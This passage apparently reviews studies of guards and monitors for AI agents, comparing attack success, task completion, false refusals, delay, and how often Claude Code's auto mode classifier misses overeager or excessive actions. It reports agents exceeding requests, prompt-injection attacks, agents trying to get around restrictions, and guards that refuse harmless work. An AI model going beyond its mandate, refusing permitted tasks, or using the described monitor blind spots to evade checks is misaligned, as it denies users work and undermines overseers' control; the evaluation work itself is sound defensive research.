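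Adding these weights to the reinforcement learning raised task completion from 85.3 to 90.7 percent on AgentDojo and from 60.0 to 66.7 percent on AgentDyn. Attack success rose by 0.3 points on each. The gains in usefulness are large and the loss of safety is small, but this comparison is between two guards. The next table includes the unguarded agent, which ran on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each cell gives attack success and then task completion, in percent. The AgentHarm column instead gives the harm score (called the malicious score in *StepGuard*) and then completion of the harmless tasks.

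| Guard | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1 / 89.7 | 21.2 / 73.3 | 22.8 / 70.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 12.3 / 93.0 | 15.7 / 70.0 | 14.0 / 67.3 |
| TS-Guard | 6.2 / 92.8 | 13.8 / 70.0 | 5.4 / 58.4 |
| StepGuard | 1.2 / 90.7 | 9.3 / 66.7 | 3.4 / 52.8 |
| ShieldAgent | 18.1 / 85.3 | 20.0 / 70.0 | 1.3 / 18.7 |

On AgentDojo, StepGuard prevented nearly all attacks, and task completion was 1 point higher than without a guard. That is about one task out of 97, so it is better evidence of no loss than of a gain. On AgentDyn, where tasks are longer and depend more on instructions the agent finds along the way, completion fell by 6.6 points, or four tasks out of 60. The paper's headline loss of 2.8 points averages the two results, which obscures the difference between them.

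The headline also leaves out AgentHarm, where completion fell by 18.1 points. All four guards in the table lowered completion there, and those that prevented more harm lowered it more. With ShieldAgent, the agent had the lowest harm score but completed fewer than one in five harmless tasks. *StepGuard* reports that no method it tested achieved a clearly favourable trade-off on this benchmark.

A gap in the training data may explain some of this loss. In a separate experiment, the developers added 1,000 examples of openly harmful requests to the data, and the guard's accuracy on recorded AgentHarm steps rose by 8.3 points. On recorded AgentDojo steps, the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe actions caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell by only 0.2 points. But they didn't test this version with a working agent, so it's unclear how much of the lost task completion the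 extra data would restore.

The developers also tested StepGuard on 100 hand-checked recordings of agent runs from an NVIDIA dataset. It correctly flagged 88 percent of the unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 24 percent of the safe ones. Half of the safe runs contained an attack that the agent had resisted, which makes them harder to judge than ordinary work.

### Checking tool calls and rewriting answers

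Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) found in *RAIL Guard* that checking an agent's tool calls made it safer with no measurable loss of completed tasks. All three work at Responsible AI Labs, which publishes the tool they tested.

Researchers wrote 400 scenarios covering financial transactions, health records, email, files and databases, and system administration. Three annotators agreed on which scenarios were safe. Four models ran every scenario under each of four conditions, for 1,600 runs per condition. Without a guard, 10.6 percent of runs included an unsafe tool call. Checking each call before it ran lowered this to 7.7 percent, and adding feedback that told the agent about any objections lowered it to 7.1 percent. Task completion was 70.2 percent without a guard, 70.8 percent with the check, and 71.3 percent with the check and feedback.

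However, this experiment could easily have missed a small drop in the completion rate. If the runs are independent, the 95 percent interval for the change from 70.2 to 71.3 percent goes from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 4. The guard's false alarm rate was about 2 percent. Even if every false alarm had ended a run, and those runs would otherwise have succeeded at the usual rate, completion would have fallen by only about 1.5 points, too little to detect here.

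Monitoring interfered little with ordinary work partly because the guard rarely intervened. With feedback switched on, agents revised their plans only 31 times in 1,600 runs, and about two-thirds of the unsafe tool calls still went through. In system administration, where agents were among the most dangerous, the unsafe rate fell only from 21.5 to 16.5 percent. The small effect on ordinary work therefore doesn't show that the guard is good at telling harmless actions from harmful ones.

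The completion rates are also inconsistent, at 70 to 71 percent in the text but 34 to 38 percent in a chart caption. If about half of the scenarios were safe, the higher range could be a share of those and the lower a share of all scenarios, but Verma and colleagues do not say so. Either way, the agents failed many tasks even without the guard, so the result is less informative about an agent that nearly always succeeds, since interrupting that agent is more likely to stop a task it would have completed.

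In a separate experiment, Verma and colleagues found that rewriting text can reduce its usefulness much more. They scored 4,276 ordinary text answers on eight qualities, including safety, privacy and transparency, and selected the 426 with an overall score below 7 out of 10. After a separate safety-tuned model rewrote these answers, 96.9 percent scored at least 7, but their average usefulness fell from 4.70 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, a 22.3 percent drop.

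The original model did better when it received the same feedback and revised its own answers. Its usefulness rose slightly, to 4.78. Only 60.3 percent of the answers reached the threshold on all eight qualities, but 86.6 percent did when transparency, accountability and inclusivity were left out. Nearly every answer failed on those three, and revision didn't improve them. According to the abstract, self-revision caused no significant loss of usefulness (p = 0.177), but that test compared self-revision with discarding the answer and trying again.

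This fits the AgentMonitor result, where a cautious editor made other agents' messages safer but less helpful. A second model may discard details that the first would keep. But the 22.3 percent loss comes from rewriting text answers that had already failed a safety check, while the finding of no measurable loss comes from agents using tools. The two experiments used different tasks and measures, so they don't show that checking an agent's actions preserves more usefulness than rewriting its reasoning.

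### False refusals by computer-use agents

*MirrorGuard* compares defences for agents that operate a computer. It reports tests of six agents on 39 harmless tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, counting how often each defence wrongly blocked or refused a task. MirrorGuard, which corrects an agent's reasoning before the agent acts, averaged 5.1 percent. GuardAgent, which ends the run when its generated checks find a violation, averaged 22.2 percent. Think Twice, an earlier reasoning corrector trained on text-based tool calls, averaged 62.4 percent.

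Correcting an agent's reasoning doesn't reliably preserve useful work. Like MirrorGuard, Think Twice corrects the agent's reasoning, but it wrongly refused most of the harmless tasks. Its training didn't cover graphical interfaces, and it received written descriptions of the screen instead of the screen itself. *MirrorGuard* suggests that Think Twice treated unfamiliar interfaces as risks.

A defence can refuse few harmless tasks because it also misses danger. A large general-purpose model with the same instructions as MirrorGuard, but without its training, refused only 8.1 percent of the harmless tasks. But agents protected by this model behaved unsafely on about half or more of the dangerous tasks from the RiOSWorld benchmark, compared with 6 to 19 percent for agents protected by MirrorGuard. GuardAgent refused more harmless tasks than MirrorGuard did, and its agents behaved unsafely on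 47 to 63 percent of the dangerous ones.

These refusal rates are only an indirect measure of lost work. The developers counted refusals instead of completed tasks because some of the agents complete very few OSWorld tasks within the 15-step limit. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, for example, completes only about 4.4 percent. A false refusal doesn't reduce the number of completed tasks if the agent would have failed anyway, but it would matter with a more capable agent. The sample is also small, so a single task changes an agent's refusal rate by 2.6 points.

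Vasudev and colleagues found in *The Intervention Paradox* that even an accurate alarm can reduce useful work. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports losses of up to 26 percentage points, but it appears to describe the same experiment, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation. It adds that when a pilot shows that interruptions do more harm than good, the developer can instead let the agent finish several attempts and choose the best one, which leaves more room for improvement in those cases. This works for answering a question, but not for tasks where an attempt could send money before the developer chooses.

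### Delay and computing cost

Monitoring takes time even when the monitor never raises a false alarm. Sun and colleagues measured how much TRIAD slows Qwen3-32B. The average time to plan a step rose from 1.88 seconds without a guard to 6.98 seconds with TRIAD, because Tri-Guard has to write its analysis and the agent sometimes has to revise its plan. The longest step went from 10.36 to 27.54 seconds. At the average rate, a 50-step task would take over four minutes longer.

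StepGuard is faster, taking 0.6 seconds and producing about 196 tokens (the pieces of text that language models process) per check on AgentDojo. An average task had 4.22 checks, so the guard added about 2.5 seconds, or 7.2 percent of the total time. TS-Guard took 0.92 seconds per check. The TRIAD and StepGuard figures come from different agents and software, and TRIAD's include the agent's own revisions, so the gap isn't a fair measure of the two guard models.

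A developer can save computation by giving most actions only a quick check. In the text experiment by Verma and colleagues, 26.2 percent of answers failed the safety threshold in the quarter with the lowest evaluator confidence, compared with 0.56 percent in the quarter with the highest. A system could therefore reserve the checks that need more computation for uncertain cases. The auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code also works in stages. According to Claude Almanac's *auto mode*, an unofficial guide, the first stage produces a single token for each action and is designed to raise an alarm easily.

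### A person approving each action

Whether auto mode makes Claude Code less useful depends on what it replaces. By default, Claude Code used to ask the user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people who see enough prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users could avoid the prompts with a sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools but needs new configuration for each new capability. They could also turn off the permission checks entirely, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations.

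Auto mode uses a classifier to approve or deny actions on the user's behalf. In August 2026 Anthropic made it the default for several subscription plans and published data comparing it with human review. Users had been approving 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the prompts were probably for harmless commands, so this rate alone doesn't prove that people were careless.

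A controlled test provides better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and replaced one routine permission prompt in each session with a dangerous command. hyrax.dev, a blog that relays the results, reports that 143 testers (13.6 percent) stopped the command, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). People stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, but the classifier's rate didn't fall.

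An automatic monitor may make an agent both safer and more useful than having a person approve each action, because it catches more dangerous commands and removes the wait for an answer. Anthropic also reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode produced about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). The monitor may not have caused all of that increase, since teams that adopt a new feature may differ from those that don't, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful work.

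The controlled test has limits too. Paid testers have less to lose from a bad command than people working on their own code, and Anthropic sells the product it was testing. Comparing how many dangerous commands the reviewers catch also doesn't show how often each would block legitimate work. But people seem to pay attention when the decision is worth their time. In the same data, users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans but 3 percent of its individual actions. A developer could ask the user to approve the plan and leave the individual actions to a monitor.

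### Errors in deployed monitors

Auto mode can still make an agent less useful than one with no permission checks. *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?*, on besthub.dev, cites a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent for the full system on 10,000 real requests inside Anthropic. Claude Almanac gives a rate of about 8.5 percent for the first stage alone. If the two figures describe similar traffic, the second stage clears about 19 of every 20 false alarms from the first.

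A false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent is low, but false alarms add up over a long session. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, one customer's team reports that roughly 10 percent of its sessions since mid-May 2026 included a denial. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate work. But if each checked action had an independent 0.4 percent chance of a false alarm, false alarms alone would produce that figure in sessions of about 26 checked actions. To tell good interventions from bad ones, someone would also have to check whether the denials were correct and whether the agent finished its task afterwards.

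In auto mode, a separate probe scans tool results for planted instructions before the agent reads them. If the probe flags one, the system adds a warning instead of withholding the result. The agent therefore still gets the information it needs after a false alarm, but it also still reads the text of a real attack.

The classifier's miss rate varies between test sets much more than its false alarm rate suggests. It missed 17 percent, or about nine, of Anthropic's 52 examples of overeager actions, in which the agent did more than the user wanted. With so few examples, the true rate could easily be half that or nearly double. It missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

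besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside stress test that found far more errors of both kinds. The researchers gave Claude Code four routine maintenance jobs: cleaning up code branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old build files. They wrote 32 versions of each, varying how specific the request was, how much an action could affect and how risky the environment was. Claude Opus, with human checks, judged the 253 actions the agent took. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions that went too far (81.0 percent) and blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable ones (19.8 percent).

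Only 160 of the 253 actions reached the classifier's final tier of checks. Auto mode missed 70.3 percent of the excessive actions among those 160, or 64 actions. The other 51 misses must have passed through an earlier tier, so a better classifier in the final tier wouldn't have stopped them.

besthub.dev argues that the 81 percent miss rate doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 percent, because the two tests used different cases. This is reasonable, but it means that neither figure describes maintenance work in general. When a user asks an agent to clean up old branches without saying which ones, the monitor has to infer the limits of the request as well as judge the command. Nobody is attacking in this situation, yet both kinds of error are common. The classifier may do much better when a command is plainly dangerous, as in the test with paid testers.

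### Monitoring as a condition for using a model

Agents that work for a long time on one task have more chances to do something the user doesn't want. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when the company's staff began using such a model, it failed in ways that earlier evaluations hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access to the model. Before restoring limited access, the company built new evaluations from those failures, improved the model's alignment, gave users more visibility and control, and added monitoring of whole runs.

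Monitoring a whole run can reveal a pattern that no single action shows, such as repeated attempts to get around a restriction. It may also prevent some false alarms, since an action that looks suspicious on its own can make sense given the earlier ones. But the monitor has to read more text as the run gets longer, and an alarm late in the run puts more finished work at risk.

OpenAI temporarily withdrew its staff's access to the model, then restored it with monitoring. A monitor that occasionally stops legitimate work can still increase the total amount of useful work if the developer would otherwise withhold the agent. But OpenAI made several changes at once, so its experience doesn't show how much monitoring contributed to restoring access.
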